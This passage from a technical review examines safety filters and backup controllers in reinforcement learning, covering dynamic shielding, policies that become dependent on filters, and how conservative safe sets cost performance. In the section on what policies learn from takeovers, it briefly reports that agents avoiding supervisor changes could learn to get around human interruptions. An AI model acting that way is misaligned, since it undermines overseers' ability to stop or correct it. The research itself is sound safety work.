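The gain did not appear on either road task or on the single gate with the freely accelerating robot, and it was negligible on the single gate with the wheeled robot. The hill-climbing car did slightly worse with dynamic shielding. For the wheeled robot among moving obstacles, return rose by only 1.1, less than the variation between training runs, and the filter still intervened about 105 times per episode.

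On the moving tasks, gains were largest where ordinary shielding intervened most. At the thick gates, the ordinary backup pushed the freely accelerating robot back outside the first wall each time it tried to enter, and most runs still could not get past that wall by the end of training. The planner got the robot past the first wall early in training, but the robot then wandered between the walls until its value estimates improved.

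The gains on the two tasks with a fixed obstacle are harder to explain by what the backup does once in control. These tasks account for more than half of the summed gain in return, but in the final tests the reported interventions rounded to zero for both filters. Recovery regret in those tests was therefore about zero, and nearly all of the difference came from what the task policies had learned. For the obstacle beside the route, the average of 8.6 and its very large spread are consistent with four of the five ordinary runs doing as well as dynamic shielding and one failing badly.

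Dynamic shielding also changes training, because the task policy learns from the planner's actions as well as its own. So the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from better recoveries and how much from a better-trained task policy. Running the planner with a task policy trained with the ordinary backup would help separate the two.

Planning is also slow. Each planned step took about 0.4 seconds to examine around 1,000 states, using unoptimised Python on a single processor thread. Ordinary shielding took between 1.3 and 2.6 milliseconds per step in Kim and colleagues' tests, although those used different tasks and software. A 0.4-second search would last four of the delivery robot's control cycles, and at full speed the robot covers 0.8 metres in that time. It would have to start braking while it waited for a plan. Faster code and parallel search would help, but the number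 of states to search grows roughly exponentially with the planning depth.

The planner also needs an exact, deterministic model, and Banerjee and colleagues leave random disturbances to future work. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that ordinary and dynamic shielding both need a description of the safe states before they can plan a return to those states.

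### The case for a simple backup

The system that rescued the F-16 student pilot has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up. It doesn't look for the route that best preserves the mission. Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons for this kind of design. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre before the aircraft flies, and it needs little computation, which matters on older aircraft with limited hardware. Pilots also trust a manoeuvre that they understand and that matches their training. The verification doesn't depend on the task policy, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that policy.

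Dynamic shielding keeps some of these advantages because its safety proof also relies on a simple backup. But its recoveries depend on a reward function and a learned value estimate, so they are harder for an operator to predict and may change whenever the task policy is retrained. A backup that only brakes can serve a delivery robot, a cleaning robot and a remote human driver without modification. A planner would need a separate reward and value estimate for each job, and a human driver can't supply a value function.

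How much return a simple backup loses depends on how often it runs. In the worked example, a backup in control on 0.1% of steps instead of 10% would lose 0.05 out of 100. Few designers would accept a more complicated system to recover that much. Similarly, when an aircraft levels its wings after its pilot has blacked out in a dive, the loss in task performance is negligible. The case for a simple backup is much weaker for a robot in a crowd, whose filter may intervene hundreds of times an hour.

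Even a backup that ignores the task can be better than none. On all eight moving tasks, ordinary shielding earned more reward than three learning methods that discourage violations through penalties or constraints. All three methods had negative returns on these tasks because they learned to stay away from the goal as well as the obstacles.

Designers can also give the filter a short menu of simple backups. Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic system that considers nine fixed manoeuvres to avoid collisions between aircraft, and systems for small drones and cargo aircraft that consider three or more to avoid hitting the ground. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then use it. Under this rule, a delivery robot that could brake, swerve left or swerve right would keep going until only one of the three would still work. Its filter would treat a state as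 recoverable if any of them worked, so the menu, unlike planning around a single backup, would enlarge the recoverable set.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, provide some evidence that a simple backup can be enough. Their filter has a linear backup controller and learns its model of the system from data. It matched or exceeded dynamic shielding's average return on seven of ten tasks, though several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. It also faced disturbances and sensor noise, which the researchers switched off for dynamic shielding because that method needs an exact model. The two systems trained their task policies differently, so the result doesn't show that the choice of backup is unimportant. On a version of the cart-pole task that rewards steady movement,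 their filter earned 30.7, compared with 65.1 for dynamic shielding and 43.2 for ordinary shielding.

In the hardest task, a simulated robot had to hop forward without falling. The linear backup could only balance it near one upright posture, and the filter intervened on every step. The robot never fell and earned exactly 1,000, which was the full bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. Dynamic shielding scored the same. The planner probably could not help because the recoverable set was too small to contain a hop.

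## Training behind a backup and the dependence it can create

In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, some of the return lost under ordinary shielding came from what the task policies had learned while training behind the shield. A third view of the performance lost to split control starts from losses of this kind. A task policy that trains behind a backup may never learn to prevent accidents itself, because the backup prevents them during training. While the filter stays on, any return lost this way is included in J_filter − J. If the filter fails or an engineer removes it, the policy may also be unsafe.

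### What a policy learns from a takeover

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy from records of what happened at each step. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write the usual record of a filtered step as

(*s*, *u*_task, *f*(*s*, *u*), *r*(*s*, *u*)),

where *u*_task is the proposed action, *u* is the action the filter executed, and *f* gives the next state. The action in the record is the task policy's, but the next state and the reward come from the filter's action. When the delivery robot proposes to hold speed 2.1 metres from the bollard and the filter brakes, the record shows that holding speed led to a safe stop. That is true of the filtered robot, and Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem relies on it. Without the filter, the same proposal would send the robot into the bollard.

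The records also contain no collisions and few states outside the region the filter protects. The policy therefore gets no practice at limiting damage outside that region, and its value estimates there are little better than guesses. A robot that loses its filter at 2.1 metres can leave the region in a single control cycle.

The reward also does not push the policy to brake on its own. Because of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe, the policy may learn to propose either holding speed or braking, and only braking is safe without the filter.

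What an agent learns behind a backup also depends on its learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common algorithms eventually learn when a supervisor changes some of their actions. Some ignore the changes, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce reward. Avoiding takeovers is useful in a delivery robot, but Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent with the same tendency could learn to get around human interruptions.

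### Adding the filter after training

One way to avoid dependence is to train the task policy without a filter and add the filter at deployment. The policy then encounters the hazards during training, but it learns a strategy suited to a machine with no filter. Once the filter is added, the policy may head for states the filter forbids and keep proposing the same blocked action.

Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter but kept the filter in the tests. Return on a simulated car that laps inside a wall fell from 19.2 to 9.0, although results varied widely between the three training runs. On the moving mass with a known best safe return, it fell from −220.6 to −230.5. The share of safe episodes also dropped, to about 98% on both tasks, so the filter got worse as well as the task policy. FAITH's filter learns during the same training, and Zhang and colleagues suggest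 that a stream of unsafe proposals made it harder for the filter to learn well. A new task policy trained behind a finished filter did almost as well as one trained alongside the filter, with returns of 18.5 on the car and −221.1 on the mass.

In the attacker–defender version of Wu and colleagues' robot game, adding a filter after training hurt the strongest policy and two others, and only the weakest policy won more often. They explain that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. They also saw feints and abrupt turns appear earlier in policies trained behind the filter, perhaps because those policies did not have to learn about falls and field boundaries by failing.

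Adding a filter after training can also help. In a simulated spacecraft docking task, one filter nearly tripled the success rate of agents that had trained without it, because obeying the speed limit it enforced was most of what the task required.

### Testing 880 agents with the filter on and off

The docking result comes from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run time assurance is an aerospace term for safety filtering. The researchers had tried to replicate published work on safe learning and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when the comparisons were fair. They therefore trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and then tested each agent 100 times with and without the filter.

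The easiest task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. The other two were spacecraft docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from a target and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The docking filters enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. A policy that simply pushed towards the target would therefore get most of its braking from the filter.

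Hamilton and colleagues tried four kinds of filter on the docking tasks. Two were switching filters and two were correcting filters, and one of each kind used a precomputed safe set while the other simulated a backup. The pendulum had only a switching filter that simulated its backup. The agents learned with SAC or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that learns only from actions its current policy has just taken. There were five training arrangements:

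- no filter and no safety penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking the speed limit
- a filter and no penalty
- a filter, with a penalty when it intervened
- a filter, with the executed action recorded in place of the proposed one, known as corrected-action training

The table gives the share of tests in which PPO agents docked in two dimensions. In each cell, the first figure is with the filter on and the second with it off.

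| Training | Switching, precomputed set | Switching, simulated backup | Correcting, precomputed set | Correcting, simulated backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% / 47% | 73% / 27% | 61% / 37% | 49% / 20% |
| No filter, penalty | 67% / 68% | 91% / 93% | 68% / 69% | 78% / 76% |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% / 83% | 92% / 34% | 96% / 23% | 96% / 19% |
| Filter, penalty | 88% / 89% | 73% / 46% | 93% / 80% | 95% / 77% |
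| Filter, corrected actions | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the filter to behave safely and successfully. Their main example is the fall from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty behind the switching filter that simulates a backup. They conclude that dependence arises only from training with a filter, and that such training always carries this risk, though only some agents become dependent.

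The table does not fully support the second part. Agents that had never trained with a filter also did much worse when the same filter was removed, falling from 73% to 27%. With the filter off, the filter-trained agents did slightly better, at 34%. So the large drop shows how much the filter helped during the test and isn't evidence that training with it damaged the policy. Across all four filters, unpenalised agents docked in 40% of the tests without a filter if they had trained with one, and in 33% if they had not.

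Chance could account for a gap of that size. The filter should not affect agents that train and are tested without it, yet success in the four groups with neither filter nor penalty ranged from 20% to 47%. Each cell covers 1,000 tests but only ten trained agents, so a few failed training runs can change the average considerably.

The other tasks showed less dependence. Nearly all the pendulum agents scored about 985 out of 1,000 with or without the filter, which they had almost stopped triggering. In three-dimensional docking, the success rate of PPO agents trained with a filter but no penalty fell by only 5 to 14 percentage points when three of the filters were removed.

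The fourth filter, which simulates a backup and corrects the agent's actions, intervened on practically every step of the three-dimensional task and made it almost impossible. Agents trained with a speeding penalty but no filter docked in 80% of tests without a filter and in 3% with this one on. Agents trained with this filter never learned to dock, whether it was on or off during testing. In this case the filter clearly prevented learning, because it left the agents almost no successful attempts to learn from.

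The SAC docking results are weak evidence about dependence, since no group docked in more than about 11% of tests. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO benefits more from training with a filter, but they note that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind.

### Why return and success disagree

In the docking tasks, an agent receives a reward of 0.0125 for each metre of progress and 1 for docking, so a successful run without penalties scores between 2 and 2.6. The test return also includes a penalty of 0.001 for each step on which the filter intervenes and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. Hamilton and colleagues applied these penalties in every test, including tests of agents that had trained without them.

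An agent can dock reliably and still have a very low return. Unpenalised agents trained in two dimensions behind the switching filter with a precomputed set docked in 85% of tests with the filter on, but their average return was −22.5. The filter intervened on 242 steps per episode, and a penalty of 0.1 for each of those steps would account for almost the whole deficit. These agents were probably travelling just above the speed limit while the filter held them back. One group of SAC agents never docked but had a higher average return of 0.1.

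Return and success rate can move in opposite directions. In three dimensions, removing the switching filter that simulates a backup raised the unpenalised PPO agents' return from −33 to −24, but their success rate fell from 50% to 44%. Success rate is therefore the better measure of whether these agents completed the task, and return mostly reflects how much they broke the speed limit.

### Penalising interventions and recording corrected actions

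In most of the PPO docking tests, adding a penalty during training helped filter-trained agents succeed without the filter. Their average success rate without it rose from 40% to 73% in two dimensions and, excluding the filter that blocked the task, from 51% to 91% in three dimensions. Agents trained with a speeding penalty and no filter reached 76% and 85%, respectively, so once there was a penalty, training with a filter made little difference to success without one.

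Training with a filter made a larger difference to unaided safety. In two dimensions, penalised agents that had trained without a filter broke the speed limit on about one step per episode when tested alone, while those trained behind three of the four filters broke it on about 150 steps per episode. Many of the filter-trained agents still docked, so their success rates don't reflect how often they broke the limit. This comparison is better evidence of dependence than the fall from 92% to 34%, because both groups had received a penalty and only one had trained with a filter.

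The size of the penalty may explain part of the difference. The penalty for an intervention is a hundred times smaller than the minimum penalty for speeding. Behind the switching filter that simulates a backup, penalised agents triggered 108 interventions per two-dimensional episode. Those interventions carried a total penalty of about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, so the agents had little incentive to avoid them. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

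Corrected-action training failed for PPO on every docking task. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way scored 851 with the filter. Without it, they scored 307 and kept the pendulum within bounds for an average of only 65 of 200 steps. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter's repeated actions near the boundary prevented the agents from exploring alternatives.

The way PPO learns offers another explanation. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and its calculation assumes that the current policy chose that action, which is false when the backup acts. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that algorithms of this type must store the proposed action, while algorithms that can learn from another controller's data, such as SAC, may store either the proposed or the corrected action. The pendulum results fit that rule, since SAC agents trained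 on corrected actions scored about 985 with or without the filter.

### Training a quadrotor with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training, separately and in combination: filtering the actions, penalising corrections, and starting each episode from a state the filter had confirmed was safe. Their correcting filter planned 20 steps ahead on each cycle. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, for a maximum return of 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so even a perfect safe policy had to cut off the ends of the figure-eight.

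Combining all three changes gave the best return. Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts also reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training. However, running the filter made each training step about five times slower, so reaching that level in simulation would have taken roughly twice as much computing time. The saving in experience is more valuable when training takes place on a physical robot.

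The researchers then varied the size of the penalty. For unfiltered policies, the penalty was a fixed amount for each step that violated a constraint. For filtered policies, it was proportional to the square of each correction, so the two sets of weights are not comparable. The table shows averages over five training runs. The last column gives the share of training steps that violated a constraint.

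| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| All three changes | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
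| All three changes | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a light penalty, the filter-trained policies were almost useless without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 fully restored the return without the filter but lowered it by 3.4 points with the filter on. Every policy still broke constraints when flown without the filter. An intervention penalty can therefore remove most of a policy's dependence on the filter for task performance while leaving some dependence for safety.

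With the filter on, the best policy trained with it beat the best policy trained without it by less than 2%, well within the variation between runs and starting points. The gain over unfiltered training with no penalty was about 7%. Safe starts alone also improved the final return considerably, so the gain can't all be due to filtering actions. Hamilton and colleagues warn about comparisons in which only the safe method trains from favourable starting states, though Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did test all their policies from the same 100 states.

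They also flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, around a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The policies had trained in simulation with added noise, and the filter stayed on during the flights. Over five flights each, the best filter-trained policy had an average return of 316.1 out of a possible 375. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 263.5, but one trained with only a penalty for constraint violations averaged 311.7. The penalty alone therefore gave most of the benefit on the real quadrotor. The filter had a clearer advantage during training, when the best filter-trained policy broke constraints on 6.3% of steps, compared with 14.3% for the penalized policy.

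### Whether the filter will stay on

The two studies disagree mainly about how the finished system will run. Hamilton and colleagues define the most effective training method as the one that consistently produces the best agents when they are tested without a filter. By that standard, they recommend training without a filter and penalizing violations or, if training has to be safe, training with a filter and penalizing interventions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that the filter is permanent, and they do not regard dependence on it as a problem as long as it stays on.

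If the filter is permanent, Hamilton and colleagues' data support training with it. In two-dimensional docking, unpenalised agents trained behind a filter docked in 92% of tests with the filter on, compared with 76% for agents trained without a filter but with a speeding penalty. Penalising interventions lowered success slightly, to 87%, and could also slow the agents down. Behind the correcting filter with a precomputed set, the average episode lasted 327 steps without the penalty and 512 with it. Agents that relied on the filter could travel right at the speed limit, which is efficient if the filter is always there. In three dimensions, however, the intervention penalty raised success with the filter on from 59% to 90%, again excluding the filter that blocked the task.

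If the filter will be removed, the penalty matters much more than the filter. Unpenalised agents performed badly without a filter in most of the docking tests, whether or not they had trained with one. The quadrotor results support the same conclusion, but they also show that the penalty has to be large enough. Corrected-action training with PPO fails under either standard.

Work from 2026 mostly supports training with a permanent filter, including the results of Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Yun and colleagues. Yun and colleagues also confirmed, by testing without the filter, that dependence can be severe. None of these studies repeats Hamilton and colleagues' comparison of penalties and filter types, so the evidence on which arrangement best prevents dependence still comes mainly from docking and one quadrotor task.

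Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that a filter is hard to run on a humanoid robot, which has little computing time to spare on each cycle and only a noisy estimate of its own state. They train a policy with a barrier filter and a reward term that favours safe proposals, then deploy it without the filter. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the resulting policies avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that made ordinary policies fail. They also prove that the filter keeps a simplified model of the robot safe in simulation, up to an error that shrinks with the time step. The proof applies only while the filter is running, so the evidence for the deployed policy's safety comes from the tests.

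A designer who plans to keep the filter may still want some protection in case it fails. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return with the filter by about 2% in simulation and 3% on the real quadrotor. In simulation, the same change raised the return without the filter from 31 to 211.

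## How much usable state space a cautious safe-set estimate removes

Even a well-trained task policy can't collect reward in states that its filter prevents it from reaching. The return lost this way is J_safe − J_filter. Oh and colleagues proved that this loss is zero for a perfect filter, but practical filters protect less than the maximal safe set, and researchers disagree about how much that reduces return. Most of the published evidence concerns the size of the set, and only a few experiments also measure task performance.

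### A braking example

A hypothetical vehicle can see 5 metres of clear path ahead and must always be able to stop within that distance. Braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so with a clear distance *d* the top safe speed is

*v* = √(2*ad*).

If the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², its top safe speed is 6.32 m/s. An engineer who worries about wet leaves might assume only 2 m/s², which lowers the limit to 4.47 m/s. If the brakes also take 0.2 seconds to act, the vehicle covers another 0.2*v* metres during the delay, so its speed must satisfy 0.2*v* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ 5. The travel times below are for a long route driven at the limit.

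| Assumed braking | Assumed delay | Top safe speed | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | none | 6.32 m/s | – |
| 4 m/s² | 0.2 s | 5.58 m/s | 13% |
| 2 m/s² | none | 4.47 m/s | 41% |
| 2 m/s² | 0.2 s | 4.09 m/s | 55% |

How much of the 55% comes from conservatism depends on the real vehicle. If the delay is real, no controller could safely drive faster than 5.58 m/s, so the delay lowers J_safe itself. The filter's conservative braking assumption then accounts only for the drop from 5.58 to 4.09 m/s, which makes the trip 36% longer. If wet leaves do halve the braking, the 4.09 m/s limit is correct on wet days and conservative only on dry ones.

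### Why the estimated set is too small

A filter that simulates braking at 2 m/s² can certify only the states that this weak backup can rescue. The simulated recovery has to end in a terminal set, a region that engineers have already proved safe under the backup. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual proof requires the backup to stay within the limits of the motors everywhere in this region. This restricts how strongly the backup may react to an error, so backups are often weak. The same controller then has to rescue the system from much farther away, where a stronger reaction would help.

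A short horizon also removes states, as it did for the delivery robot. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) prove in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that lengthening the horizon never shrinks the recoverable set if the model is exact and the backup keeps the system inside the terminal set once it arrives. For the vehicle above, a one-second horizon would lower the limit to 4 m/s, which is below every speed in the table.

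A smaller terminal set requires a longer horizon. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an object moves along a line, can accelerate or brake by at most one unit, and must not cross a boundary. The backup already brakes as hard as it can, but the terminal set begins two units from the boundary and the filter simulates only two seconds. The highest speed the filter can certify at a distance *d* therefore works out to √(2*d*) − 1, compared with √(2*d*) for the maximal safe set. Five units from the boundary, the limit is 2.16 instead of 3.16. A horizon of about 5.7 seconds would close the gap at that distance without changing the backup or the terminal set.

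Designers also replace the true set with a shape that a computer can check quickly, such as an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid is always convex and symmetric, while the true set may be neither. Even if the true set were a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79% of the box in two dimensions, 31% in four and 8% in six.

A safe set can also be too small because it has to cover every operating condition at once. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot following a path of varying curvature. If engineers certify a single region for all curvatures, it contains only the states from which the backup can recover on every bend, so the sharpest bend they allowed for also restricts the robot on straight stretches.

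### Margins for disturbance and model error

The filter simulates the backup with a model, but wind or an error in the model can push the real system off the simulated path. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how far apart the two paths can get. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, then after τ seconds the gap is at most

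(δ/*L*)(e^{*L*τ} − 1),

where *L* limits how quickly nearby paths can separate under the backup. The filter must keep each simulated state at least that far from danger.

Their test uses another object moving along a line, with a disturbance of up to 0.08 units of acceleration. *L* is 1, so the margin is 0.14 units after one second, 0.51 after two and 4.3 after four. When margins grow this fast, a longer horizon can shrink the recoverable set instead of enlarging it.

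Much of this margin is unnecessary. A constant push of 0.08 for four seconds moves the object by 0.64 units and changes its speed by 0.32. The formula is loose because it must hold for any system with the same *L*, and tighter formulas exist for particular systems. If the backup controller makes nearby paths converge, the margin for a bounded disturbance levels off instead of growing exponentially.

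The remedy that van Wijk and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper is to estimate the disturbance while the system runs, by comparing its measured motion with the model's prediction. The margin then has to cover only the error in the estimate and any later change in the disturbance. After *t* seconds, the error is at most

e^{−λ*t*} δ + (δ_v/λ)(1 − e^{−λ*t*}),

where λ is the speed of the estimator and δ_v is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change. In one version of the test δ_v is 0.016, so with λ set to 1, for instance, the limit on the error would fall from 0.08 to 0.016. If the disturbance is constant, the error shrinks to zero and the margin disappears.

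In simulation, the filter with the estimator allowed higher speeds than one with a fixed worst-case margin, and both kept the object safe. A filter with no margin let the object cross the boundary, so some of the states that a margin removes are unsafe. The task controller only pushed towards the boundary, so the higher speed shows that the filter was less restrictive but doesn't show better performance on any task.

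Another common approach is to estimate the largest disturbance from data and multiply it by a safety factor. Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, object that it is unclear how to choose a factor that ensures safety without being far too cautious. They instead look for the linear model that explains all the recorded data with the smallest disturbance. If a new measurement contradicts the model, they recompute the model, the backup and the safe set while the system runs. This avoids an arbitrary margin at the start, but safety is not guaranteed between the contradiction and the end of the update.

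### Comparison with the maximal safe set

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of computing a safe set. The first, Hamilton–Jacobi computation, solves a partial differential equation over a grid of states and closely approximates the maximal safe set. The second simulates a backup controller. The third, sum-of-squares programming, searches for a polynomial that is positive only on provably safe states. It proves safety by writing certain expressions as sums of squared polynomials, which can never be negative.

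In the first test, a simplified car had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. The backup steered it towards the centre and held a target speed. The Hamilton–Jacobi set was the largest, followed by the backup's set. The sum-of-squares set was the smallest, even though the researchers had made simplifications that should have enlarged it. They had limited the polynomial to the fourth degree, which restricted the shapes it could take.

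They then gave the backup stronger steering and a target speed of zero, and its safe set became almost identical to the Hamilton–Jacobi set. The original gap therefore came from the choice of backup, not from the method itself.

A backup with a large recoverable set can still reduce task performance when executed. The improved backup stops the car, which would lose a lot of time in a switching filter. A correcting filter never has to execute the backup, so it can benefit from the larger set without losing that time.

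In the second test, an aeroplane had to keep a minimum distance from another that flew straight. The backup simply turned at the maximum rate, in a direction that depended on which side the other aircraft was on. The states it could not rescue were almost the same as those that no controller could rescue. The researchers assumed that the other aircraft would hold its heading, so the result doesn't extend to a pilot who tries to cause a collision.

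These results show that a simple backup can come close to the maximum, but only for systems with three state variables. Chen and colleagues also ran a backup-based filter on a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, at about 33 milliseconds per step. The other two methods can't handle a system of that size, so there was no maximal set for comparison. Chen and colleagues show the sizes of the sets in plots, without giving volumes, and don't measure task performance.

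### Enlarging the set

Several methods published in 2026 try to recover the missing states. Van Wijk and colleagues use one controller to bring the system back to the terminal set and a second, gentler one to keep it there. Only the second has to satisfy the strict conditions inside the terminal set, so the first can react as strongly as the motors allow. For an object moving along a line, they made the first controller's reactions 30 times stronger. They also tried an approximation of the controller that reaches the target fastest. Their plots show a much larger safe set in both cases, but the paper gives no volumes.

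In another test, a simulated quadrotor had to land in a narrow space between two walls while its task controller steered toward the goal without accounting for obstacles. The backup controller returned the quadrotor to hover at a fixed point, so the filter had to keep it close enough to get back there within the horizon. With the standard filter, the quadrotor stopped well short of the goal. Adding a separate recovery controller made the safe set much larger and let the quadrotor get closer, but it still did not reach the goal. It did so only with a third version, which adjusted the recovery controller during the flight so that the simulated recovery ended deeper inside the terminal set. The comparison does not include completion times or returns.

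Chun and colleagues enlarge the terminal set itself. Starting from a small terminal set, they use sum-of-squares programming to find a polynomial controller and a larger region from which it can safely reach the original set. They try to maximise the region's size indirectly, by alternately moving its edge outwards and adjusting the polynomial that defines its shape, and may find only a local optimum. The resulting safe sets were noticeably larger in plots, again without figures for volume. The task controller stayed in control for longer in the example with an object on a line, and for slightly longer on a quadcopter. Both task controllers only applied a constant command, so there was no task performance to measure.

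Another option is to merge the recoverable sets of several backups, as in the menus of manoeuvres that Hobbs and colleagues describe. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) uses a single correcting filter for the whole merged set, which relaxes the conditions for backups that don't apply in the current state. The proof assumes that wherever sets overlap, some action satisfies all of their conditions.

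Ong and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. They used five backups, each settling the satellite at a different angle. The task controller followed a path that swung in and out of the permitted range. With all five backups, the satellite could follow the path up to the edge of that range, which it could not do with only one backup.

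In their second example, a satellite had to follow an elliptical orbit around the asteroid Bennu while staying outside a debris field and within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre. The satellite tracked the orbit more closely when the filter simulated a backup than when it used only the small terminal set. It tracked best with four simulated backups, following the orbit for a significant part of the mission. The comparison is visual and gives no tracking errors or set volumes. However, the published settings place the whole desired orbit between 450 and 1,150 metres from the asteroid and clear of the debris. A satellite could stay on such an ellipse without using its engine, so the filter, not the safety rule, caused most of the poor tracking with the smaller sets.

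Jäger and colleagues apply similar ideas to a Simplex switching filter on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before the robot runs, they divide the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a safe region for each. While it runs, the filter combines only the regions for the curvatures just ahead, so the usable region can be larger than one certified for every curvature. The check takes 0.03 milliseconds on average. They show the difference between the regions in a plot but don't test the robot with the smaller one.

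They do give figures for the benefit of a second backup. The backup that drives at 1.0 m/s could recover from 752 cells of the state space at every curvature, and the one that drives at 1.5 m/s could recover from 664. The cells vary in size, so these counts are only a rough guide to volume. In 1,000 simulated runs per arrangement, the researchers reversed the task controller's steering for three seconds and recorded how far the robot was from its path when the backup took over.

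| Backup | Mean distance at takeover | Largest distance at takeover | Mean time under backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 2.82 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 2.34 s |
| Both | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 2.46 s |

With both backups, the task controller kept control until the robot was 8–12% farther from the path on average. The robot always stayed within 1 metre of the path. But its task was to follow the path, and its steering was faulty, so the extra freedom only let it stray farther. That freedom might help a good controller cut a corner or pass a pedestrian, which this test did not include.

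Allowing for model error had a larger effect than adding the second backup. The filter predicts where the task controller will take the robot and checks whether a backup could recover from there. When the simulation matched the model exactly, predicting one step of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot stayed within 1 metre of the path only if the filter predicted at least 10 steps ahead. Predicting farther ahead makes takeovers happen earlier, whereas simulating the backup for longer lets them happen later. Going from 10 to 15 steps reduced the robot's greatest distance from the path by 0.21–0.35 metres, while the second backup had added less than 0.05 metres to the average distance at takeover.

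Looking 10 steps ahead was enough to keep the physical robot within its 1-metre limit with either backup alone. With both backups, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Looking 15 steps ahead prevented this, but the robot then never strayed more than 0.68 metres, leaving about a third of the permitted distance unused. A larger estimated safe set may therefore need a larger margin in practice, which cancels some of the gain.

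### Lost volume and lost return

The volume of a safe set is easy to compare across methods, but it says little about return. Suppose again that a filter passes every action that is sure to keep the system in a smaller set *C*. Let τ be the first step on which the best safe policy would take an action that the filter forbids. Then

J_safe − J_filter ≤ E[ γ^τ ( V\*(*s*_τ) − V_C(*s*_τ) ) ],

where V\* is the best safe return from that state and V_C is the best return from it without leaving *C*. The proof is short. A policy can copy the best safe policy until step τ and then follow the best policy available inside the set, so the filter can't cost more than the difference between the two from that point on. The volume of *C* does not appear in the formula.

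In the braking example, halving the assumed braking removes 29% of the safe combinations of speed and distance within 5 metres. A vehicle that drives as fast as it safely can then takes 41% longer, but one that only needs to travel at 4 m/s loses no time on a clear path. Chun and colleagues' original set omits many states that matter even less. For example, it excludes an object one unit from the boundary moving away at a speed of five, even though it is in no danger. Adding all such states would greatly increase the set's volume without helping a task that lies in the other direction.

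A small region can also be essential. Suppose a round robot 0.6 metres wide delivers parcels between two rooms, each 10 metres square, through a doorway 1 metre wide. Its centre can move 0.4 metres sideways within the doorway. Keeping the robot an extra 0.25 metres from every wall removes only about 10% of the positions available in the rooms, but it closes the doorway and prevents all deliveries between them. Forbidding half of one room removes 25% of the positions but doesn't affect deliveries if the robot never needs to go there.

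The landing test is a real example of the same problem. The second filter's set was much larger than the first's, but it still did not include the goal, so the success rate stayed at zero. In Yun and colleagues' tests, tracking error also did not fall in fixed proportion to the growth of the set. Similar enlargements of the recoverable set reduced the main error by 45% for the vehicle and 56% for the quadrotor. For the quadrotor, they counted only states relevant to the task, which is more informative than total volume because it leaves out states the quadrotor would never use.

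## How many takeovers are unnecessary

A takeover is unnecessary if the task policy would have stayed safe had it kept control. A filter built around a backup controller can make unnecessary takeovers constantly, but a least-restrictive filter never makes one, because every state on a safe path belongs to the maximal safe set.

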